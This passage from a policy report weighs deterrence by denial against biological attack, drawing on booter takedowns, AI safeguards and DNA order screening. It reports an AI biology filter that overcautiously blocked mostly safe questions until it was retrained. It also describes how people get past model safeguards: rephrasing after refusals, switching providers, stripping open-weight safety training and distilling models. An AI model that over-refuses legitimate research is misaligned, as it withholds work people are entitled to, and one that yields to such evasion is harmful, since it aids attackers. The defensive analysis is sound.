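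On December 14, 2022, American, British and Dutch police began the largest operation yet against booters. They seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the biggest services, about half of those operating. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose targets, tracked the results in four sets of records. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the records covered more than 47 million attacks.

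The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent for six weeks at most. Even a 40 percent fall over the full six weeks would amount to less than 5 percent of a year's attacks. The real effect was probably smaller, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four datasets showed a significant fall the previous December, when there was no comparable operation.

Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. Their new addresses mostly looked like the old ones but drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. The number of attacks recovered anyway. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived the operation, and smaller ones set up to serve the rest of the market. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. The rest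 may have given up or gone somewhere the researchers couldn't see.

A second wave in May 2023 had no clear effect on attacks. Police seized 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized once, and all 11 returned. The operators seem to have prepared. After registering a new address, the typical booter took eight hours to get back online in the first wave and two in the second. The share of seized addresses that operators had registered with American companies, which cooperate readily with the FBI, fell from 88 to 69 percent between the waves. The numbers are small, but this looks like displacement to less cooperative suppliers. Vu and colleagues also suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, in which case the second wave hit those hardest to discourage.

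Earlier results depend on what researchers count. After the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found an immediate fall in traffic from attackers to the machines that amplify their attacks, but no significant change in traffic to victims. *Booting the booters*, published the same year by Ben Collier and colleagues, did find significant falls in attacks after takedowns. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, reporting on their work, says the booter market was suppressed for months, whereas Vu and colleagues put the recovery at about six weeks. The Glasgow report says arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks.

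### Were the customers deterred?

A fall in attacks after a seizure may reflect defence rather than deterrence, since someone who can't attack because a booter is offline may still want to.

Twenty-three of the 48 booters in the first wave never returned, and a few operators explained why in chat channels. One called the income risky and unsustainable and expected more police action. On Hack Forums, a popular site for amateur hackers, users took the risk of arrest more seriously than they had five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. But these people feared being caught, which is deterrence by punishment. There is much less evidence that people gave up because they thought an attack would fail.

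Britain's National Crime Agency came closer to denial by setting up fake booters, which let visitors register and then showed them a warning. Customers who suspect that any seller may be the police have less reason to expect anything for their money and more reason to fear arrest. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded after roughly a week. In an online experiment in *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), partly disrupting the delivery of goods made a market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. This suggests that police can harm an illegal trade by making it unreliable, even if they can't close it. Buyers in an experiment have far less at stake than criminals, though.

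Police have also tried warnings. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and the effect vanished soon after they stopped.

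Other countries copied the idea with less success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing attacks in each country with attacks in similar countries that ran no adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks rose by about 30 percent during one campaign in the Netherlands and fell by about 36 percent during the one in Portugal. One significant rise and one significant fall are weak evidence that the adverts work. The method could have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers knew which country each attack hit but not where the attacker lived.

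Moneva and Leukfeldt offer a plausible reason for the difference, which is that police were also visiting potential offenders at home while the British adverts were running. A home visit is far more convincing than an advert, but far harder to repeat for every teenager who searches for a booter.

The police have since expanded the campaign. In April 2026, 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to booter customers, seized 53 web addresses and arrested four people (Security Affairs, *Operation PowerOFF*, 2026). Europol, the EU's police agency, says the work is now in a "prevention phase" that includes more search adverts (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026). In September, American officials seized NightmareStresser, a booter with more than 550,000 users, after seizing another address connected to it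 in 2022 (Greig, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, 2026).

No evaluation of the 2026 operations appears to exist yet, and trade press reports differ on the trend in attacks. In September, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reported fewer but more intense attacks and gave the police some of the credit. A month later, *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported growth. Neither trend would show what the police achieved, because other things also changed, including the number of hijacked computers available to attackers.

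### How well the comparison fits biology

A failed attack sets the attacker back much more in biology than in cyber crime. Someone whose booter attack fails has lost a few minutes and perhaps a few dollars, and can try again at once. A failed biological attempt may have taken months of work, money and secrecy. The same drop in the chance of success should therefore deter more people in biology, except for groups with plenty of money and patience, such as Aum Shinrikyo. Biological attackers can also usually make far fewer attempts, which matters because repeated attempts can eventually get past even good defences.

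Physical work is also harder to restart. A booter operator needs a new web address and a copy of the software, and can have both within hours. A group that loses its laboratory has to find premises, equipment and materials again, and any supplier or neighbour might notice. Al-Qaeda did not quickly replace its laboratory near Kandahar. If police or a careful supplier interrupts a biological plot, the delay should last much longer than the six weeks that Vu and colleagues measured.

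Fischerkeller and Harknett's objection to deterrence is weak here too, because biological attackers and defenders are not in constant contact. In most years, hardly anyone attempts a large-scale biological attack, so deterrence can aim to keep attempts rare.

One disadvantage of that quiet is that would-be attackers learn little about the defences. Booter customers could read in a chat channel within hours that a site was down. Someone considering a biological attack has few recent failures to learn from and may never hear that a supplier refused an order. Even so, some booter customers' computers kept sending attack requests to seized sites for months, apparently because nobody had noticed the takedown.

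Cyber and biological attacks differ most in what happens when denial fails. A typical booter attack lasts five to ten minutes, and then the website comes back. Nye's standard of partial prevention suits harm of that kind, because victims can recover and defenders can learn from each attack. It may not be enough against biological attacks, because a single success could cause an epidemic that kills people in many countries before anyone knows it was deliberate.

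Partial prevention would still be very valuable. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attack that kills a million people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Cutting that chance by 40 percent would save an average of 4,000 lives a year, a far greater benefit than a 40 percent cut in denial-of-service attacks. But it would still leave an expected 6,000 deaths a year, which no government should accept the way it accepts some level of burglary.

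The value of denial also depends on which attackers give up. Vu and colleagues would count it as a significant success if takedowns turned booter attacks from a mass-market crime into a problem of a few skilled individuals. That goal is sensible for websites, since most of the damage comes from the large number of amateurs. In biology, stopping only the amateurs could leave most of the danger in place, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers.

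Getting help from AI is the part of a biological plot that most resembles a cyber attack. Asking a model a question costs almost nothing, a user can rephrase it after a refusal, and someone whose account a company bans can look for another provider, much as booter customers did. Users of an open-weight model don't need an account that a company could ban. The discouraging findings on cyber attacks therefore apply mainly to the part of a plot that happens at a computer, and denial has better prospects where the attacker needs a laboratory, materials and suppliers.

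## Can safeguards on AI models deter?

Safeguards on an AI model can take away only the help the model would have given. In the worked example from earlier, a person attacks if they put their chance of success above 20 percent. Suppose they estimate 17 percent without AI and 24 percent with it. If safeguards block the help and the person realises this, their estimate returns to 17 percent and they give up. Someone whose threshold is 10 percent would attack with or without AI. Safeguards also fail to deter a person with the 20 percent threshold if they expect a different model to help, because their estimate stays at 24 percent.

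Safeguards can therefore deter only people who would decide to attempt an attack with AI's help but not without it, and nobody knows how many there are. The one large laboratory trial found that models from mid-2025 gave beginners little benefit, but newer models give better advice. Deterrence also depends more on how much help people expect from AI than on how much they would actually get.

This group could matter even if it is small. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, deterring the unskilled ones prevented few successful attacks because most would have failed anyway. That is no longer true if a model can supply some of the missing skill.

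### What developers do

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, according to *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) by SecureBio, the nonprofit whose staff re-examined the Active Site trial. SecureBio's test has 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. Some cover the narrow topics that SecureBio thinks every model should restrict, some cover risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the rest are harmless or nearly so. Over a month of repeated testing in autumn 2026, most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to answering 57 percent.

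Some companies also run automatic filters, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a filter on Claude Fable 5 detects a restricted biology topic, Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, answers instead. Users can see the switch, so they learn that the strongest help is out of reach. Filters and refusals can back each other up. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions of OpenAI's model with full safeguards refused every request in one hazardous test, and OpenAI corrected a weakness that the testers had found in one layer of the safeguards.

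Staff also look for misuse that automatic systems miss. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and, when relevant, tell governments.

Verified access relaxes the limits for people who can show a good reason. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company reviews an institution's safety and security controls and its planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers, although OpenAI still blocks anything associated with making weapons.

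Companies can also keep some biological abilities out of general release. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted customers can use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, are also available only to vetted organisations.

| Safeguard | Chance of success | Cost of trying | Chance of being caught |
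|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Lower, if the model keeps refusing | Slightly higher | Unchanged |
| Automatic filters | Lower, because the help is worse | Slightly higher | Higher, if staff review what the filters flag |
| Monitoring and bans | Lower, until the person finds other access | Higher | Much higher, if the company tells the police |
| Verified access | Lower for people who don't qualify | Much higher for an impostor | Higher, because the company knows its customers |
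| Holding back abilities | Lower, unless another model offers them | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Of these, monitoring seems the most promising for deterrence. A user stopped by a refusal or filter can try again with little effort or risk, and easy repeated attempts weaken any barrier. Monitoring makes trying again riskier if each attempt might bring a visit from the police. That is partly deterrence by punishment, and it works only on someone the police could reach.

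But a flagged conversation is very weak evidence that the user means harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them mean harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a thousand will point to a real threat. No company could report all of them, and no police force would want it to. If verified access removed 90 percent of the false alarms by exempting honest scientists from the filter, about one flag in 110 would be real, and investigators could follow up much more easily. Verified access can thus make monitoring more effective as well as save researchers some trouble.

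### Five cases from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people might have been using its products to develop biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence about its own products before. The report also described cases involving hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. The cases date from the eight months before publication, and Anthropic banned the accounts of the people involved.

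All five cases involved working scientists who were studying viruses or toxins in ways that could help medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. They had hidden their locations because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their regions. Four of the cases had links to a state. One project was due to take place at a military research institute, another was due to take place at a state-associated laboratory, and two belonged to state-supported research programmes. The scientist in the fifth case worked at what seemed to be a credible institution.

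Anthropic does not claim that any of the users meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether the military institute's research "was meant to be weaponised", as Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic could not tell what one scientist's work was for, even after the scientist had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

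Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have been useful for weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, by McPhillips at CNN, less precisely describes all 35 as efforts with potentially concerning activity.

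This evidence shows little about terrorists. The search covered only activity linked to states, so it could not have found a cult or a lone attacker. Anthropic picked the five cases because they were notable and new, so the absence of terrorists among them doesn't show that none were using Claude. These scientists also had training, laboratories and colleagues, which most non-state actors lack.

The filters' mixed record in these cases is also a poor guide to how they would perform against terrorists. They blocked the highest-risk work in two cases but mostly let the work continue in the other three. Anthropic says it built them to keep novices from making known weapons, and that no filter can reliably judge a trained scientist's intentions. A novice terrorist is closer to the kind of user they were built to stop. Anthropic also notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often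 not very sophisticated, so the least capable are probably the easiest to catch. A novice who poses as a student would be harder to spot.

The closest case to a non-state actor in Anthropic's publication is in the section on conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen, which Volz identifies from the context as the Iran-backed Houthi militia, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its engineers asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, but the group had already built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

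Houthi engineers treated failure as a problem to work on, much as Aum Shinrikyo did. But the Houthis are a poor comparison for a small cell because they govern territory and have an army, and rockets are very different from biology.

### Did the bans discourage anyone?

Anthropic describes what happened after a ban in only one of the five biological cases. That case involved a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. After a filter blocked a request, Anthropic investigated, and in May 2026 it banned the service's accounts and worked with partners to shut down the network behind them. The operator regained access within days and also began sending biology questions to other companies' models. The research that had prompted the investigation continued.

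This looks similar to the booter market. The operator had customers to serve and could use other suppliers, so a ban was a business problem. The scientists using the service may hardly have noticed. This is only one case, and nobody has published what became of the others.

In another case, safeguards limited the help a scientist got but did not discourage them from carrying on for weeks. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept the scientist on its weakest ones, and the company estimates that these helped mostly with clerical work and planning advice. In the terms used here, that is defence rather than deterrence, but it is worth having, because the scientist would have got much better help if the strong models had been open.

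A terrorist might respond differently to a ban. A scientist who works for a state has little to fear when an American company reports them to the authorities, because their own government is paying for the work. Someone plotting alone in Manchester or Ohio lives within reach of the police who would receive the report, and has no organisation to arrange new access. Bans and police reports should therefore frighten such a person more than they frightened these scientists. How much more depends on whether the person knows that companies report misuse, and a later section covers the effect of publicity.

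A user's chance of success depends on the most capable model that will help them, so one company's safeguards are not enough. If five companies refuse and a sixth answers, the five refusals have only delayed the user by a few hours. Denial requires safeguards on nearly every capable model, and some models have no owner who can enforce them.

### Open-weight models and the value of delay

Developers can train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training. For this reason, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory panel at the Atlantic Council think tank, concludes in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that even well-hardened commercial safeguards are not enough.

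The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so safeguards on closed models protect the public from any particular dangerous ability for about that long. If a closed model becomes able to give a novice dangerous help in January, and open-weight models catch up in July, the safeguards have protected the public for six months. After that, they may still stop someone who doesn't think to look elsewhere, but anyone who does can get the same help from an open-weight model.

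Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may shorten the gap. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have run covert campaigns to distill Claude, and that in its own research a copied model could gain dangerous abilities even when few of the copied conversations concerned biology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its products, so its account deserves some caution, but the research finding is plausible because much of what makes a model useful in biology is general reasoning.

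The standard reply is that delay is valuable if people use it to build other defences. As a made-up example, suppose a new ability adds one percentage point to the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people, and a defence that cancels the extra risk takes a year to put in place. Without safeguards, the public faces the extra risk for the whole year, which means 10,000 expected deaths. If safeguards hold the ability back for six months while people build the defence, the public faces the extra risk for only six months, and expected deaths fall to 5,000. If nobody starts on the defence until an open-weight model with the ability appears, the public still faces the extra risk for a full year, only later.

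The argument for delay is sound, but it depends on someone building defences in the meantime. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) offers vetted developers and US government partners access to its life-sciences model for work on public health and biological defence. The company argues that advanced AI should give defenders an advantage over attackers. That is sensible, and closed models suit it well, because a company can give defenders an ability months before attackers can download an equivalent. It is less certain whether governments can do much in six months.

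Delay works less well as deterrence. A person who expects a free model to match today's best one by the summer has a reason to wait, which is displacement in time. Waiting can derail a plot, since members of a group may leave, fall out or talk to the police, and a lone attacker may lose interest or get help. Safeguards probably stop some impulsive people in this way, but a patient group would lose little by waiting.

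### Are chatbots the right thing to guard?

Jason Kaelber, who uses AI to engineer biological products and studies how viruses jump between species, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that stronger safeguards on the leading models probably won't prevent biological threats the way they might prevent cyber attacks. He thinks the key tools for biological design are specialised models trained on biological data, rather than the chatbots most people encounter.

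Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes researchers who used specialised AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, some of which worked in the laboratory. Kaelber thinks such tools now let moderately skilled people do design work that used to need experts, and he expects the necessary teams to get smaller. He doesn't think AI can invent a wholly new virus, or that anyone can make one without the biology supply chain. He therefore wants defence to rely mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses.

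His objection is strong for trained scientists. A virologist who already runs specialised software gains little from a chatbot's explanations, so its refusal does little to hinder them. But this report is about non-state actors, and most of them are not virologists. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Batalis works, analysed the tools available in autumn 2023 and judged that people with scientific training did not need AI to work with known agents, but might use specialised design tools to go further. Those without training are the ones a chatbot could teach. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* adds that the design software still takes expertise and equipment that most of the public lacks.

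General models can also now operate some of the specialised tools. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 freely available protein-design software and asked it to produce molecules that would bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many medicines. Outside laboratories tested the results, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. A person who couldn't run the software might get such a model to do it, so a safeguard on the general model also limits who can use the specialised tools.

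This suggests that safeguards on chatbots are still worth having against amateurs, who are also the people they are most likely to discourage. It doesn't show that safeguards work against someone who can run the software unaided, so Kaelber still seems right about states and experts.

### The cost to honest researchers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost every question about biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the switch to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had expected and accepted the frustration because a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months to build and a single case of misuse could be catastrophic.

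In August, about two months after launch, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 percent in its tests, while checking that harmful requests still generally triggered it. The more cautious original filter had therefore mostly blocked questions that Anthropic later judged safe to answer, such as what a lab result means or how an illness works.

Professional scientists still bear most of the burden of these safeguards. Fable 5.1 continues to send life sciences research questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers researchers up to $50,000 of free credits per project, but a biologist with those credits can still not get the best model's help with their own subject. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work.

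Some legitimate biological research helps defend against biological attack. Designing a vaccine or studying how a virus spreads can be hard for a filter to distinguish from preparing to misuse the virus. Blocking more requests isn't always safer, because a safeguard that slows vaccine researchers could make an outbreak last longer.

Verified access is the obvious remedy, and Weber wants to require it of anyone who uses AI at this level of biology. The difficulty is deciding who counts as verified. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and promised to widen access in coordination with the US government. OpenAI widened access more quickly. A September update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) announced that the model was available worldwide to eligible organisations, and in October *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored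 access for academic laboratories. A small laboratory in a poor country may still struggle to qualify, and outbreaks often begin in places with few large institutions.

Monitoring also reduces privacy for honest users, because investigators need records of what people asked. To address this for businesses, Anthropic has a system in which customers keep the data on their own servers and, by default, do any human review themselves.

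Verification would also do little to stop an insider. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case worked at an army laboratory and would probably have passed any check on his employer. Access programmes keep untrained people out, but laboratory security has to stop trusted insiders.

### What the law requires

Most of these safeguards are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of advanced AI, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements.

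The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act's preamble lists lower barriers to biological weapons among them. Since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law doesn't require a particular filter or refusal, so its effect will depend on what the Commission accepts as adequate.

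The United States has no equivalent. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense pointed out in July 2026 that no federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. Reporting on Anthropic's findings in September, McPhillips wrote that AI companies were "largely policing themselves", that the Trump administration had worked to undermine state laws, and that Congress had so far been unwilling to act. The federal government has other ways to intervene. It helped Anthropic set up the access programme for life scientists, and it used export controls to restrict Mythos 5 for a time.

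Law can strengthen deterrence by raising the standards of the least careful companies. A developer with strong safeguards can't stop a customer from going to a rival, but a rule that binds every developer can leave that customer fewer alternatives. Such a rule would also help careful companies, which now lose frustrated biologists to competitors with looser limits.

European law covers sufficiently capable open-weight models as well as closed ones. A developer who wants to sell in Europe therefore has a reason to test a model for biological risk before publishing it, and perhaps to hold it back or remove some of its abilities. The law can do the most before release, because afterwards the Commission can fine the developer but can't retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded. A fine may also matter little to a developer with no business in Europe.

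## Can screening DNA orders and controlling laboratory supplies deter?

Someone who uses an open-weight model to plan a biological attack still needs physical materials. Governments that want to control those materials have focused on the companies that make DNA to order. Scientists send these companies genetic sequences online, receive the DNA by mail, and use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops, among other things.

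Many of these companies screen their orders. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes a two-stage process. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) The company compares the sequence with databases of sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins. It also confirms who the customer is and where they work, and considers whether the order makes sense for a laboratory like theirs. Most orders clear the automatic check without delay. Staff review the rest and may fill the order, ask the customer to explain it, or, in rare cases, refuse it.

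### Why screening appeals as denial

Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed AI model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also applies to trained scientists, whom a chatbot's refusal hardly hinders.

The case for concentrating on DNA comes largely from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening, wrote the paper. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 points at which someone could obstruct a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous virus depends on made-to-order DNA, which is hard to produce at home. A DNA order also reveals what the customer wants, whereas a sale of pipettes reveals almost nothing. Sentinel Bio's staff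 have a stake in the answer, but the point about pipettes is hard to dispute.

Screening can also expose the person ordering. Someone whose question a chatbot refuses may face no consequences, but a suspicious DNA order can give the police a customer to investigate. In the formula, screening lowers p, the chance of success, and raises q, the chance of capture. It also happens fairly early in a plot, before someone has spent months on laboratory work and become reluctant to waste the effort.

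Screening can't stop an insider such as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters. It probably wouldn't have affected most of the plots in START's database, where many of the biological cases involved toxins and amateurs. It matters most for the rare plot that could start an epidemic.

### The law in December 2026

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the screening of DNA orders to software that private organisations developed in the mid-2000s for DNA companies to use voluntarily. The American government published its first comprehensive screening guidance in 2010, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

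In April 2024 the Biden administration went further with a framework under which anyone receiving federal money for life-science research would have to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed it, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, it was unclear whether they had done so, according to a letter from Senator Ossoff's office (2026).

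The White House finally published a replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people and institutions with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government is phasing in the policy and plans for it to take full effect by October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

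The policy binds buyers through their grants, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A future president can also change it. NIST's new duties depend on funding, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as saying that the agency had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money. Endy nevertheless called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

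Only Congress can bind every supplier. NTI wants it to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and pass the resulting law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The law would cover all suppliers, resellers and makers of DNA machines, whoever their customers were, and would give the Department of Commerce a year to write binding rules. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins, so sponsors would have to introduce them again.

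The prospects for a bill of this kind look fairly good. Large American DNA companies support a law covering the whole market because they now compete with firms that skip the cost of screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, shows that scientists, technology executives and former White House officials support one too. Since the bills already have support from both parties, the change of majority should matter less than it does for most legislation. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) also lists a less ambitious option for Congress, leaving the subject to the executive branch and supervising what it does.

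Screening is voluntary in Britain, where the government published guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In August 2026, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reported that ministers were considering new or amended legislation that would make companies check that customers were legitimate and tell the authorities about worrying orders.

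The European Union has no binding requirement either. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory. It would be a regulation, so it would apply in every member state without separate national laws. The European Parliament and national governments have to approve it first. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only a first debate on it in June 2026.

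New Zealand came closest to passing a screening law. *New Zealand proposes regulatory requirements for nucleic acid synthesis screening* explains that its Gene Technology Bill would have let the government require domestic suppliers and machine makers to screen. The governing parties were still negotiating over the bill in May 2026, and it had not passed its second reading by August. News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) reports that more than 60 bills were due to lapse before the November election. The Gene Technology Bill was very probably among them, though a new parliament can revive lapsed bills.

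| Place | In force in December 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Buying rules for people with federal life-science funding, fully in force from October 2027 | Bills to cover every supplier |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Legislation that ministers are considering |
| European Union | No EU-wide requirement | Mandatory screening under the Biotech Act |
| New Zealand | No specific screening law | A bill that has probably lapsed |

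### The weakest supplier

Voluntary screening of DNA orders could be much better. IFP reports that a 2025 audit found many suppliers filling orders they should have stopped, though critics disputed the audit's method. In another study, screening tools had trouble with AI-designed sequences, and developers then improved the tools.

Even perfect screening tools would deter few people if attackers could go to a supplier that doesn't use them, much as booter customers could move to another site. A person who is sure that one company never checks its orders has no reason to worry about how many others do.

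The result is different if the person can't tell which suppliers screen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening supplier refuses 90 percent of dangerous orders and that half of those refusals lead the police to the customer. After any other refusal, the person picks another supplier at random and tries again until they get the DNA or the police catch them.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that one order goes through | Chance of eventually getting the DNA |
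|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Going from no screening to 20 percent of suppliers lowers a person's eventual chance of getting the DNA by only 10 points, while going from 80 to 100 percent lowers it by 26. In the earlier worked example, four barriers left a person with a 0.24 chance of success, and the threshold for giving up was 0.20. If a fifth of suppliers screened orders, adding DNA screening as a fifth barrier would lower the chance to 0.22, and the person would still try. If half of them did, it would fall to 0.17 and the person would give up. These figures leave out the greater risk of arrest, which would raise the threshold.

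Deterrence here depends mostly on the police. If nobody followed up refusals, a patient person would eventually get the DNA at any of these levels of screening. Suppliers that RAND interviewed did not know what the authorities had done with the reports they received. Better reporting, which the new American policy requires, might therefore do as much for deterrence as better screening tools.

IFP describes a more detailed model, which Sentinel Bio built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. It follows an attacker who may be deterred before ordering, may find a supplier that doesn't screen, may be caught, and may try again. The results follow a similar pattern, with almost no gain from raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent and quick improvement above 50 or 60 percent. The authors set a target of 80 percent by 2030, but admit that the exact figure isn't special. The model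 can't show that screening deters anyone, because the chance of deterring the attacker is one of its inputs.

IFP's evidence for deterrence comes from car theft. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. IFP reports that car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had the device. Owners without LoJack benefited too, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it and so couldn't switch to unprotected ones.

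The comparison supports keeping attackers uncertain, but it makes DNA screening look more effective than it is. A professional thief who steals 50 cars, each with a 2 percent chance of carrying a transmitter, has a 64 percent chance of taking at least one that does. A biological attacker may need only a few orders to succeed, so a 2 percent risk on each would hardly matter. DNA screening therefore needs far wider coverage than LoJack did. LoJack also worked mainly as deterrence by punishment, and the thieves it discouraged stole for money.

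IFP wants governments to preserve "strategic ambiguity", meaning enough uncertainty about who screens that a bad actor can't pick out the companies that don't. This is hard to combine with certification, because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know who is certified, and a bad actor could use the same information to avoid those suppliers. The conflict shrinks as certification spreads, and disappears if every supplier has to screen. Until then, a government could limit who sees the list, and companies without a certificate could screen without advertising it.

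### Market access and common standards

No government can regulate every DNA company in the world, but one with a large market can set conditions for selling into it. IFP cites a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants, though no German law required it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening worldwide in this way, through commercial incentives instead of treaties.

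By IFP's count, about 70 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the European Union. If all three required screening, attackers would have far fewer suppliers to choose from. China's participation is essential because it has a third of the companies, more than any other country. IFP reports that leading Chinese suppliers have already taken significant steps, but reaching the 80 percent target would still require the others to follow.

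The new American policy covers only part of that market, since a supplier with no federally funded customers loses nothing by ignoring it. NTI therefore argues that a rule tied to funding can narrow the gap between careful and careless companies but can't close it. Import rules could cover every shipment into a country, whoever paid for it, but they would be harder to enforce because customs officers can't tell what a small tube contains by looking at it.

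Common standards address a different weakness. Companies can all claim to screen but do it very differently. According to RAND, even members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members all screen, keep their own databases and handle suspicious orders in their own ways. An attacker refused by one company might succeed with another. A consortium of companies, scientists and officials has now sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and NIST will maintain an official list for the American policy. NIST will also test suppliers and tools instead of relying on suppliers' claims.

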